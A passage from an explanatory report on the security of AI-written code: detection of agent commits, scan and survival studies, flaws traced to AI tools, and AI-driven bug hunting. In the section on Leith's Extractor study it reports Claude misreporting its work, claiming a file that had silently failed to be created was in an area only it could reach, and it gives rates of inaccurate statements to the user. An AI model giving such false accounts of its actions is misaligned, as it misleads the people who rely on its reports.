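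Nobody has measured r. If a flawed example raised the chance of a new flaw by 35.4 percentage points, a rate of 0.2 per year would require one very similar task about every 21 months. That is plausible in a busy project with many similar drivers or file formats, but much less so in a small program. The effect would probably also be weaker for one flawed function among several safe ones than in the experiment, where all the surrounding code was insecure. The model leaves out secure code, which agents also copy, so copying could reduce the total number of flaws in a mostly secure project.

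Copying also makes bug lifetimes harder to measure. If an agent copies an eight-year-old mistake today, the copy has its own introducing commit and counts as a new flaw written by the agent.

The model assumes that people find each copy separately. Suppose instead that whoever finds one immediately searches for the others and removes them all. If the discovery rate is constant, the expected number of copies made before that happens is R. With a lifetime of four years, the total falls from 4 to 0.8.

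## AI-written code followed in public repositories

Researchers study projects on GitHub and similar sites to learn how often agents write flawed code in everyday work, which laboratory tests can't show. Anyone can read the code on these sites and its history. Researchers first have to work out which parts an AI wrote. They then scan those parts for weaknesses and follow what developers do with them.

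### Recognising AI-written commits

Git stores a name and an email address with every commit, but nothing about the tools that the author used. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history) for four kinds of trace:

| Trace | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
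| The agent's own account | Commits from the account of Devin, an autonomous agent | Agents that work under their user's name |
| Text in the commit message | A line that names Claude as co-author | Commits whose message lost the line |
| A tag in the author's name | "(aider)", for the coding tool Aider | Users who leave out the tag |
| A configuration file | CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Claude | Which commits the agent wrote |

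No single kind of trace is enough to identify AI-written code in public repositories. In data up to autumn 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits from the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about thirty times as many. In their December 2024 data, 92,276 projects contained GitHub Copilot's configuration file, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried a trace of Copilot.

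Other researchers start from pull requests, often using AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI's current coding agent, which shares the name Codex with the company's older model, opened 814,522 of these, and Claude Code opened 5,137. Claude Code has more commits than Codex, however, which has only 843. Khosravani and Mockus explain that projects often combine all the commits in a Codex pull request into one when they accept it, which removes the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly and includes its name. Codex therefore dominates studies of pull requests but hardly appears in studies of commits.

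The two sources also contain different kinds of work. For Devin, which appears in both, new features make up 45% of pull requests but 21% of commits, while bug fixes make up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits.

Even a clear trace doesn't prove that the agent wrote the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 accepted agent pull requests from AIDev by hand. The agent had written all of the substantive code in 67% of them. A person had written part of it in 22% and all of it in 6%, and the rest were unclear. Studies can also make the opposite mistake, counting AI code as human because the developer didn't disclose it. This is harder to measure, but undisclosed AI code is probably common by now, since most professional developers use agents every week. Both mistakes make AI and human code look more alike, so these studies may underestimate the differences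 between them.

### Security warnings in accepted code

The largest scan is by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected 302,579 commits by five AI assistants from 6,299 projects, and ran static analysers on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit. If a warning was new and concerned a changed line, they counted it as an issue that the commit had introduced. They found 484,366:

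| Kind of issue | Number | Share of issues | Share of commits that introduced at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Code smells are habits that make a program harder to maintain, such as leaving unused variables behind, so the total mostly measures how hard the code is to maintain. About one commit in sixty introduced a security issue, and those commits introduced more than four each on average.

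A security issue here is a warning that may or may not point to a vulnerability. The most common type was path traversal (38% of security issues), in which a user might be able to reach files outside the intended folder. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all kinds by hand and judged 86% to be real.

AI commits also removed existing issues, including slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. People might have done no better, since new code tends to bring new warnings whoever writes it. Liu and colleagues chose not to include a human comparison group because developers may use AI without leaving a trace.

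*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) reports an earlier scan with the same limitation. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for comments that credited an AI tool, using phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They scanned 7,117 files with the static analyser CodeQL and found weaknesses with a CWE class in 861 of them (12.1%). The share was 16% for ChatGPT's Python files, 9% for its JavaScript and 2.5% for its TypeScript.

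More than 90% of the files came from ChatGPT, and people at the time mostly copied its answers into their own code. Schreiber and Tippe attributed everything below the comment to the AI, although the first weakness was typically 43 lines further down, where a person may have written the code. They also suspect that students and beginners credit AI tools more often than professionals do. Their ranking of the tools is also doubtful. They report one weakness per 1,739 lines of Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines of ChatGPT's, but dividing their total lines by their total weaknesses gives about one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the order.

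*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by five AI agents with 4,027 by people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 of these for text patterns that suggest one of eight CWE classes, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The clearest difference was in passwords and keys written directly into the code, which appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones.

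The agents differed more from each other than from people. The share of pull requests with a match was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. Claude Code's pull requests were longer, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, so they had more chances to contain a match. The number of matches per line was similar for all groups. The samples were also small, with about 56 matching pull requests from people and about 23 from Claude Code.

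Text patterns are a crude way to find vulnerabilities. One of Kraishan's first patterns wrongly flagged ordinary import lines as unsafe file paths, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. A text search can find a password in the code, but it can't detect a missing length check.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Agents' contributions introduced more security weaknesses than people's did, and more dependencies (outside packages that a project uses) with known vulnerabilities. Xia and Miller scanned every commit in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026, using a static analyser and a tool that looks for vulnerable dependencies.

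The two studies may disagree because they cover different agents. Codex opened 59% of the agent pull requests that Kraishan scanned, and it had one of the lowest rates. Xia and Miller looked for agents' names in commits, a method that finds very little of Codex's work and a lot of Claude Code's. They also used a more capable scanner than Kraishan's text search, and their data are more recent. It is unclear which difference matters most, so the evidence doesn't yet show whether agents' accepted code generally triggers more or fewer security warnings than people's.

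### Reverts, edits and repairs

Researchers can also watch what developers do with the code later. The most drastic response is to revert a change, which means undoing it completely. Kraishan followed accepted pull requests for 90 days:

| Author | Pull requests | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
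| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance would explain. Users choose which agent gets each task, so Codex may have had easier ones.

Kraishan's revert percentages are surprisingly high. By comparison, Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted only 1.6% of human commits and 1.1% of Claude Code's commits in the same projects. Kraishan looked for commits that touched a pull request's most-changed file and mentioned a revert in the commit message, so the count may include reverts of other changes to that file.

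Kraishan also counted follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Dividing by length could explain most of this roughly tenfold difference, because Claude Code's pull requests were almost ten times as long.

Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 projects and recorded when a later commit first changed or deleted each line. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each line entered the project, developers had modified 28.0% of the lines written by AI agents and 34.5% of those written by humans. These percentages give every pull request equal weight.

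The researchers summarise the comparison as a hazard ratio of 0.83. A hazard is the chance that a line not yet modified will be modified in the next short period. If developers modify 100 out of 10,000 such human-written lines in a given week, a ratio of 0.83 means they modify about 83 out of 10,000 such agent-written lines in the same project. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 0.93, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

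The result depends on how the researchers weight lines of code. When they weighted every line equally, the ratio was 0.91 with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, which is compatible with no difference. A few huge pull requests dominate that estimate, including one that supplied 42% of Devin's lines. The lower hazard also came mainly from Copilot and Codex and was absent in the first two weeks.

The same team tested this sensitivity in a second study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which analysed the data in 88 ways. For the agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the choice of analysis changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on the choice of analysis. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code, but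 only 3 did after the researchers accounted for how often lines in the same project change together.

Agent code compares less favourably with human code in studies of repairs. Xia and Miller also found that developers modified agent and human code at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, was 46% higher for agent code. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of accepted agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The odds were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects, which implies a human rate of roughly 3%.

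Both sets of findings can be true if developers change agent code less often but a larger share of those changes are bug fixes. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code and 32.5% of those that modified human code, a difference that could be due to chance.

Results can also depend on how a study identifies bug fixes. The second study by Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with 618 human labels, using a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. When the team repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the labelling method. However, Xia and Miller had combined keywords with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed closely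 with a hand check of 100 commits.

A higher repair rate can be partly a good sign. Half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week, when developers still remembered the code well. If people inspect agent code more closely because they distrust it, they will find more of its flaws early, and fewer will stay hidden. Xia and Miller's data give some support to the value of inspection. The maintenance burden of a project's agent code was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of its changes that the project accepted without review. This is a correlation, and projects that review fewer changes may differ in other ways.

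### Why unchanged code can still be unsafe

In the invented web service, the line that copies the display name stays unchanged from March 2026 to September 2030. A study like *Will It Survive?* would count that line as a complete success. Developers change code when they want it to do something new or notice a problem. A line that works for ordinary users, in a part of the program that nobody needs to extend, can stay the same for years whether or not it is safe.

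Rahman and colleagues make the same point and tried to test for it. They reasoned that if agent code survives only because its defects surface later, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the changes to it. They saw no sign of this in their data. But a defect that nobody has found doesn't lead to a bug fix, so the share of fixes in the first months can't show how many defects remain. Test files also complicate the comparison between agent and human code, because developers change tests less often and tests made up 36% of the lines from supervised agents, compared with 24% of human lines. A flaw in a test file rarely endangers users.

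The disappearance of flawed code is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues checked whether the issues that AI commits had introduced were still present in the latest version of each project:

| Time since introduction | Issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
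| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

Nearly four fifths of the newest issues were already gone, and the share was about the same for those more than nine months old. If issues disappeared at a constant rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. A likely explanation is that developers rewrite or delete much new code within weeks and hardly touch the rest. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved when its file disappears, even if nobody knew about the problem. They also searched every branch (a parallel version of a project), so some of the missing issues may come from abandoned branches.

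The 22.7% survival rate is very weak evidence of how many security issues survived, because it covers issues of all kinds and fewer than one in twenty concerned security. Even if all or none of the security issues had survived, a rate between about 19% and 24% for the other issues would give an overall rate of 22.7%.

Some flaws in AI-written code last much longer than others. In a Microsoft project, Copilot added a database query that was open to SQL injection, and it stayed for several weeks until the maintainer reorganised the code. In December 2024, Devin added a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server didn't answer. That line was still in the project's latest version when Liu and colleagues checked. Neither case led to a vulnerability report, so anyone relying only on such reports would have missed both.

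### Which commit came before a bug fix

Researchers can also start from bug fixes and look back at earlier commits. Khosravani and Mockus took bug fixes made by people and checked whether an AI had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes that followed an AI commit by the AI's share of all commits in the project.

Khosravani and Mockus found that AI commits came before human bug fixes much less often than chance would predict. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits, and bug fixes were unrelated to who made the previous commit, about 30 out of 100 fixes should follow one of the agent's commits. If only 10 do, the ratio is 10/30, or 0.33. The reported ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands (an open-source agent), and 0.56 for Aider.

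The comparison covers only fixes made by people. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the original code also made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to its pull requests. If the same is true of direct commits, the ratio leaves out most repairs of AI code but few repairs of human code.

Developers have also had less time to find bugs in recent code. Claude Code appeared in early 2025, so its oldest commits were only about eight months old when these data end. In a hypothetical project, people write all the code for many years, and then an agent takes over half of the commits. The agent and the people introduce bugs equally often, and a bug lasts 2.1 years on average, as Qu found for Linux. If the discovery rate is constant, most of the bugs that developers fix in the next eight months date from before the agent arrived, and only about 7% are the agent's. Dividing that 7% by the agent's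 50% share of recent commits gives a ratio of 0.14, even though the agent introduces bugs as often as people do.

This 0.14 shows that timing alone can produce a ratio well below 1, but it is not a benchmark for the reported values. It is calculated as if researchers knew which commit caused each bug, while Khosravani and Mockus look at the last commit to the file, which is often more recent.

Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with blame tracing on 357 cases. The two methods agreed on whether a person or an AI had made the earlier commit in 99% of them, but this is weak evidence that the shortcut can identify AI commits, because it pointed to an AI in only about seven cases and blame tracing in about four. Between 15% and 46% of recent commits were also missing from the data, so the true previous commit was often absent. Khosravani and Mockus call this analysis their weakest evidence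 on code quality.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used blame tracing on pull requests and also found a smaller share of bug-introducing commits among agents than among people. The agents' share fell over time, which the paper suggests may reflect better models. Right-censoring would produce a similar decline, because newer commits have had less time for their bugs to be found. These results are evidence against a large number of AI-written bugs that people notice and fix within months, but they don't measure how many bugs in the same commits take longer to surface.

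### How much a few months can reveal

The exponential formula for lifetimes, with the average of 1,501 days from the eleven C and C++ projects, gives a rough idea of what share of eventual discoveries would fall within each study:

| Study | Follow-up | Share of eventual discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | 30 days | 2% |
| Kraishan | 90 days | 6% |
| Xia and Miller | Up to 13 months | 12% |
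| Rahman and colleagues, *Will It Survive?* | Typically about 7 months | 14% |

The figure for Xia and Miller is lower than one might expect from 13 months because much of the code entered the projects late in the study. The estimate assumes that the code arrived at an even pace.

These percentages are based on past discovery rates in C and C++, but many of the projects in these studies use Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. With the 59-month median that Robinson and colleagues found for JavaScript packages, the share discovered after 90 days would be closer to 3%.

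With so few discoveries, even a large difference between agents and humans would be hidden. Suppose that 1% of the 3,035 human pull requests that Kraishan followed, or about 30, contained a vulnerability. People would find roughly two of them in 90 days. If Devin's pull requests were twice as likely to contain one, about 44 of its 2,185 would, and people would find two or three, which is too close to the human count to reveal the difference. Kraishan didn't count discovered vulnerabilities, and reverts are an even less direct sign of them.

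Longer follow-up would help, but the results would describe older agents. The code in Kraishan's study already dates from July 2025 or earlier, more than a year before the paper appeared.

Static analysis can find flaws in public repositories without a wait for them to surface, but, as in laboratory studies, it finds only those that a scanner could already recognise when the code was written. A general-purpose scanner would probably have had no rule for the netfilter leak, and developers had no reason to revert the commit within 90 days because of it.

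## Flaws traced back to AI-written commits

A scanner's warning may not point to something an attacker could use. Researchers can avoid this doubt by starting from vulnerabilities already reported and fixed, then tracing each one back to the commit that introduced it. *Vibe Security Radar*, from the Georgia Tech security lab SSLab, does this for AI-written code. It covers advisories (public notices about vulnerabilities, with or without a CVE number) published since 1 May 2025. By 24 March 2026, the lab had linked 78 of them to AI-written code.

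### From an advisory back to an AI tool

According to its method page, Vibe Security Radar collects advisories from several public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. A language model analyzes the fix to identify the flaw and the relevant files. Blame tracing on those files then produces a list of suspect commits, and the software checks each one for marks of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. The language model then assesses whether each marked commit caused the flaw.

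This last check removes false alarms but can't recover missed cases. If blame tracing wrongly points to a human commit, that commit has no AI mark, so the model never examines it. Such errors are common enough that *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), which needed the commits that introduced vulnerabilities to test AI reviewers, accepted a suspected commit only after separate validation.

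Mistakes by coding agents get past review and reach users, and the number of recorded cases rose quickly. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives about 18 cases for 2025 and 56 for the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* breaks the 56 down into six in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. The total of 74 dates from 20 March, so the March figure doesn't cover the whole month. Of the 74 flaws, 14 were critical and 25 were of high severity. Some let an attacker run commands on somebody else's machine or get around a login.

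The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* splits the March cases by tool: 27 for Claude Code, four for GitHub Copilot, two for Devin, and one each for Aether and Cursor. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code comes first mostly because it always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The counts therefore do not rank the tools by safety.

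### The estimate of 400 to 700 cases

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases in open-source software. He bases this on projects such as OpenClaw, which lets people give tasks to an AI agent through chat apps. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and relies heavily on vibe coding, but its developers have removed most of the AI marks, so the lab could confirm only about 20 cases there.

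If AI wrote all of OpenClaw's flaws, the lab missed about 280 of them. Adding these to the 74 it found gives 354, which is already close to the low end of Zhao's estimate. The multiplier therefore depends a lot on how typical OpenClaw is. The lab may find nearly all the cases in a project that keeps the marks AI tools leave in commits, but it may find none in a project whose developers accept Copilot's suggestions line by line.

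The lab plans to recognise AI-written code by its style, such as its variable names and error handling. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) took a similar approach, applying a detector to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records. Some CWE classes were overrepresented in code the detector attributed to AI, and almost identical insecure snippets appeared in unrelated projects. AI-introduced defects lasted longer where human review was shallow.

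A detector can find AI-written code that isn't labeled as such, but, like an automatic reviewer, it can raise many false alarms when its target is rare. If AI wrote 1% of the changes and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written ones, about half of the flagged changes would be human-written, even if the detector caught every AI-written change.

### Some cases with dates

The tracker's dashboard shows the severity, tool and programming language of each recent case, but not when the flaw entered the code. For a few cases, other details narrow down the date.

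In August 2025, the lab linked two vulnerabilities to Claude Code. One, in the n8n-workflows project, let outsiders reach files beyond the intended folder. The other, in the x402 software development kit, was a failure to check input properly. Claude Code had appeared only early that year, so neither flaw could have been much more than six months old.

An OpenClaw flaw had an even shorter life. The program can restrict who may send it messages through a particular chat service. If an owner turned on the restriction but left the list of permitted users empty, OpenClaw accepted messages from everyone. This invented line of TypeScript would have the same effect:

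```typescript
if (allowed.length > 0 && !allowed.includes(sender)) reject();
```

When the list is empty, the first condition is false, so the program never rejects anyone. The flaw affected only versions 2026.2.22 and 2026.2.23. These numbers appear to be release dates, so the flaw probably lasted a few days.

In a third case, the dates are known exactly but the author of the code is disputed. The data company Snowflake had a script in a public repository that ran whenever anyone opened an issue (a bug report or request). The script inserted the issue's title into a command before trying to make the title safe, so anyone could run their own commands by putting a single quote in the right place in the title. The script also had a condition that looked like a safeguard, but it compared a bot's name with a property of pull requests that issues don't have, so it was always true and let everyone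 through. According to the security company Wiz (2026), the flaw went live on 18 June 2026. An AI agent from Wiz exploited it, and Wiz reported it on 23 June. Snowflake repaired the script the same day.

Wiz first attributed the flaw to GitHub's Copilot because the merged commit named Copilot as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* explains that Snowflake had combined all the commits of a pull request into one, which kept the co-author line from a Copilot commit that had changed a different file. The unsafe change was in a commit dated 25 August 2025 under a Snowflake engineer's name, and GitHub maintains that a human wrote it. Wiz corrected its post and now considers it unclear whether the engineer had AI help. Its chief technology officer says in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*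 that "just looking at co-authors of the PR is not enough."

The flaw has no CVE record, but the case shows a weakness in any method that relies on AI marks. Blame tracing would have led to the combined commit, which introduced the flaw and carried an AI mark. A model used only to check whether this commit caused the flaw would have returned yes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searches for the same kinds of marks on commits that fix vulnerabilities, therefore treats them as signs of possible AI involvement, not proof of authorship.

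The combined commit also makes the flaw's age ambiguous. The flaw was found five days after it went live, but 302 days after somebody wrote it.

### A code base written entirely by Claude

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a project whose authorship is clear because an AI wrote all of it. The project, Extractor, is a 21,000-line Python program that recovers the message formats used inside Apple's software. Over several weeks, Claude wrote all of its code, its 1,467 tests and its 210 commits in response to 678 instructions. Leith also had many of the session transcripts, which include mistakes that Claude corrected before making a commit. A tracker that starts from a project's history cannot find these mistakes.

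Leith searched the transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a successful run of the same tests. After excluding cases where Claude had broken the code on purpose to check that the tests would fail, Leith found real errors in 15 of 105 rounds of code generation (14.3%). Eight errors were in the tests, three arose because Claude had changed the code correctly but forgotten to update the tests, and only four (3.8% of rounds) were in the program's logic. With so few cases, the true rate of logic errors could be anywhere between about 1.5% and 9%.

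These were the errors that Claude's own tests caught. Leith didn't count vulnerabilities, and an error that Claude overlooked in both the code and the tests would not appear in the transcripts. Most blocks of code never changed after Claude first committed them. Nearly 80% of the later changes were in three modules that do the main work of decoding Apple's programs, where Claude often had to experiment to learn how something worked.

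Leith also checked about 3,900 statements that Claude had made to the user, using two AI models as judges and a human to check 400 of the verdicts. The results from one of the judges were as follows:

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Single facts, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| Explanations of how existing code works | 91.1% |
| Diagnoses of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| Proposed changes and repairs | 79.4% |

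The last figure is too low because it counts proposals that the user chose not to adopt. Excluding those proposals raises it to 93.4%. Even so, between a fifth and a quarter of Claude's responses contained at least one inaccurate statement, not counting proposals.

In one case, a program was missing some values from long lists, and Claude proposed raising the limit on how many machine instructions the program would read. The user asked for a test first. Claude raised the limit from 1,000 to 4,000 and then to 30,000, but recovered no additional values. The cause was an unrelated gap in how the program decoded jumps. In another case, Claude's attempts to create a file silently failed, but Claude told the user that the missing file was in a separate area that only Claude could reach.

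A wrong diagnosis can leave a flaw in place after an apparent fix, and the commit message may then record the wrong cause. The session transcript is better evidence, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some of the transcripts for Extractor that way.

### Why traced flaws look young

The flaws traced to Claude Code above were at most about half a year old. Right-censoring would make them look young even if flaws in AI-written code lasted as long as any others. Khosravani and Mockus date the large shift towards agents in open-source projects to after December 2024, and the amount of code has grown rapidly since.

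A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the number of flaws agents write per year grows in step with their code at rate g, and that people find each hidden flaw at a constant discovery rate d. If agents write W flaws a year now, they were writing W × exp(−g × a) a year at a point a years ago. A share exp(−d × a) of those older flaws is still hidden. Adding up over all past years gives:

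```
flaws written so far   = W / g
flaws still hidden     = W / (d + g)
share found so far     = 1 − g / (d + g) = d / (d + g)
```

The flaws that people find today at age a are the ones written back then, times the share still hidden, times d. Their number is proportional to exp(−(d + g) × a). This is an exponential distribution again, but it falls faster than the true distribution of lifetimes:

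```
average age at discovery = 1 / (d + g)
```

Flaws in the eleven C and C++ projects lasted 4.1 years on average, so d is 1/4.1, or about 0.244 per year. If AI-written code doubles every year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. People would then have found 0.244/0.937, or 26%, of the flaws, and these would appear to have lasted about 1.1 years on average. Waiting won't raise either figure as long as the growth continues, because new code keeps the average age low.

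The apparent lifetime also says very little about the true one:

| True mean lifetime | Code doubles yearly: found so far | Apparent lifetime | Code doubles every 3 months: found so far | Apparent lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 10.1 months | 15% | 3.7 months |
| 4.1 years | 26% | 12.8 months | 8% | 4.0 months |
| 8.2 years | 15% | 14.7 months | 4% | 4.1 months |

If the amount of code doubles every three months, flaws that last twice as long as in the past would raise the apparent lifetime by only about five days. Recent growth may have been faster. Khosravani and Mockus counted roughly 850,000 Claude Code commits in data from October 2025, and Zhao put the total on GitHub at over 15 million by March 2026. The two counts used different methods, but if they are comparable, the number of commits doubled about every five weeks.

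In the model, all flaws are equally hard to find, but in reality the early discoveries will mostly be the easy ones. Suppose that half of the flaws take one year on average to find and the other half take eight, and that the amount of code doubles every year. People would have found 59% of the easy flaws and 15% of the hard ones, so about four fifths of the known flaws would be easy ones.

In the model, the number of flaws discovered per month grows as fast as the code, even if the code gets no worse. The rise from six cases in January to 35 in March is therefore not evidence that agents had started writing worse code.

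The age of the code also makes it hard to compare agents with people. Zhao told The Register that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio. Claude Code alone appears in more than 4% of public commits. If AI had caused only 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities, its code would be far safer than human code, which he doesn't find credible. He attributes the low number to cases the lab can't detect.

But the count would also be low because AI coding started recently. If the total amount of new code were steady and flaws lasted 4.1 years on average, only about 22% of the flaws found today would be less than a year old. If agents had written 4% of the past year's code and made mistakes as often as people, they would account for about 0.9% of the flaws found today. Only 24% of Georgia Tech SSLab's 46,831 advisories, or about 11,200, had a fix the lab could trace, and its 78 AI cases are 0.7% of those.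 If the lab catches nearly every case, agents introduced flaws about as often as people. If it misses as many as Zhao thinks, agents account for 3.5% to 7% of the traceable flaws, which is four to eight times their expected share.

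## AI auditing of old code and the speed of repair

The estimates so far assume that people will keep finding flaws about as slowly as they did in the past. Discovery may be speeding up, because AI systems now search old code on a large scale. If it speeds up enough, people might find a flaw that an agent writes today within months. Fuzzers, an earlier kind of automatic tool, raised a similar hope ten years ago.

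### What fuzzing did to lifetimes in Linux

Modern fuzzers record which parts of a program each input reaches and use that to choose the next inputs. Open-source projects began to use them widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to first uncover some very old vulnerabilities in Linux, which would briefly raise the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year. Once those had been fixed, constant fuzzing would catch new vulnerabilities soon after their introduction, and the average would fall considerably.

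To check this, they compared the lifetimes of memory errors, which fuzzers are well suited to finding, with those of all other Linux vulnerabilities fixed between 2011 and 2020. If fuzzing had changed lifetimes, the two groups should have diverged after 2016. They didn't, and neither the expected rise nor fall appeared.

Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities with known origins were memory errors in Linux, each more than 13 years old. The fuzzer syzkaller had found two of them in USB drivers. One researcher had reported a batch of USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, when he resumed the work. Two other researchers then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found still more flaws in extensively fuzzed versions of Linux. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that fuzzing a complex system once is not enough. Each new technique finds flaws that the previous ones missed, so the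 expected rise in lifetimes may last many years and the fall may be postponed repeatedly.

Their data may also miss part of the benefit, because most of the more than 3,000 Linux bugs that syzkaller had found and developers had fixed never received a CVE record. The data end four years after fuzzing became common, which is less than the average lifetime of a Linux vulnerability.

### The public record for 2026

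AI systems can read code as well as run it, so they may find flaws that fuzzers miss. Lbath and colleagues looked for their effect in more than 300,000 CVE records published up to the end of October 2026:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (January to October) |
| People and groups credited as finders, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
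| Share with a severity of critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |

The number of CVE records more than doubled and was still rising at the end, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Six of the organisations that issue them, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux project, accounted for two thirds of the increase.

Only 2.4% to 2.8% of records in each quarter of 2026 named an AI as the finder, and these records account for about 4% of the increase. Most records don't mention any tool, so both figures are lower bounds and the true share could be far higher. Epoch AI, a research group that examined the disclosures of 21 large organisations, considers it almost certain that easier discovery caused some of the increase.

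Two other changes fit that explanation. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, after their share had fallen every year since 2022. Perhaps people with little experience can now find flaws using a model. Companies and projects also published 2.8 times as many records about their own software, while outside researchers and bug bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. The owners always had access to their code, so something must have made searching it easier or more urgent.

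Lbath and colleagues also measured the age of each flaw, from the release that introduced it to its fix. They focused on severe flaws at least ten years old. Between July and October 2026, finders reported such flaws at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before, depending on the type of software.

Most of that increase comes from the larger number of records. Suppose a month in 2025 had 100 dated records, 10 of which were old, severe flaws. If the total then rises to 400 and their share to 17%, there are 68 such flaws, nearly seven times as many. In the actual data, the share of old flaws rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Coverage is also uneven, because Lbath and colleagues could date most of the Linux records but only 2% to 3% of the others.

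### A flaw from 1998

Some of the old flaws were in code that experts had examined for years. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an outsider crash any machine running the system. It also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg. Anthropic says the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human guidance.

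The FFmpeg flaw was exceptionally old. Vulnerabilities in that project had lasted 1,092 days on average, and if their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, only about one in 200 would last 16 years.

Provos (2026), who wrote the OpenBSD code, recalls in *The day after the zero-days* that he added it in November 1998 with a faulty comparison of two numbers. He reviewed the code himself and then forgot about it, and none of the project's famously careful reviewers noticed the mistake. The flaw isn't among the roughly 40 that Ozment and Schechter estimated were still hidden in OpenBSD 2.3, because that version came out six months before he added the code.

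Provos later found the flaw again with his own free program, which guides a model through fixed stages of an investigation. It worked with two weaker Claude models and with GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Each audit cost from tens of dollars to a few hundred. This was an easier test than the original search because Provos already knew there was a flaw to find. Even so, it suggests that people outside a few AI companies can now look for such flaws, including people who mean to exploit them.

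### Why a sweep makes flaws look older at first

The average age of flaws at discovery can rise even as every flaw is found faster, as a hypothetical project shows. The surge in old flaws being found therefore doesn't mean that new ones take longer to find.

The project is 20 years old. Each year, its developers introduce 100 easy flaws, which people find after two years on average, and 20 hard ones, which nobody finds. By now, 400 hard flaws have piled up, with an average age of ten years. Then a new tool arrives that finds any flaw, easy or hard, after one year on average:

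| | Flaws found in the year | Average age when found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 2.0 years |
| First year with the tool | 423 | 7.0 years |
| Second year | 232 | 5.5 years |
| Third year | 161 | 3.6 years |
| Fifth year | 126 | 1.5 years |

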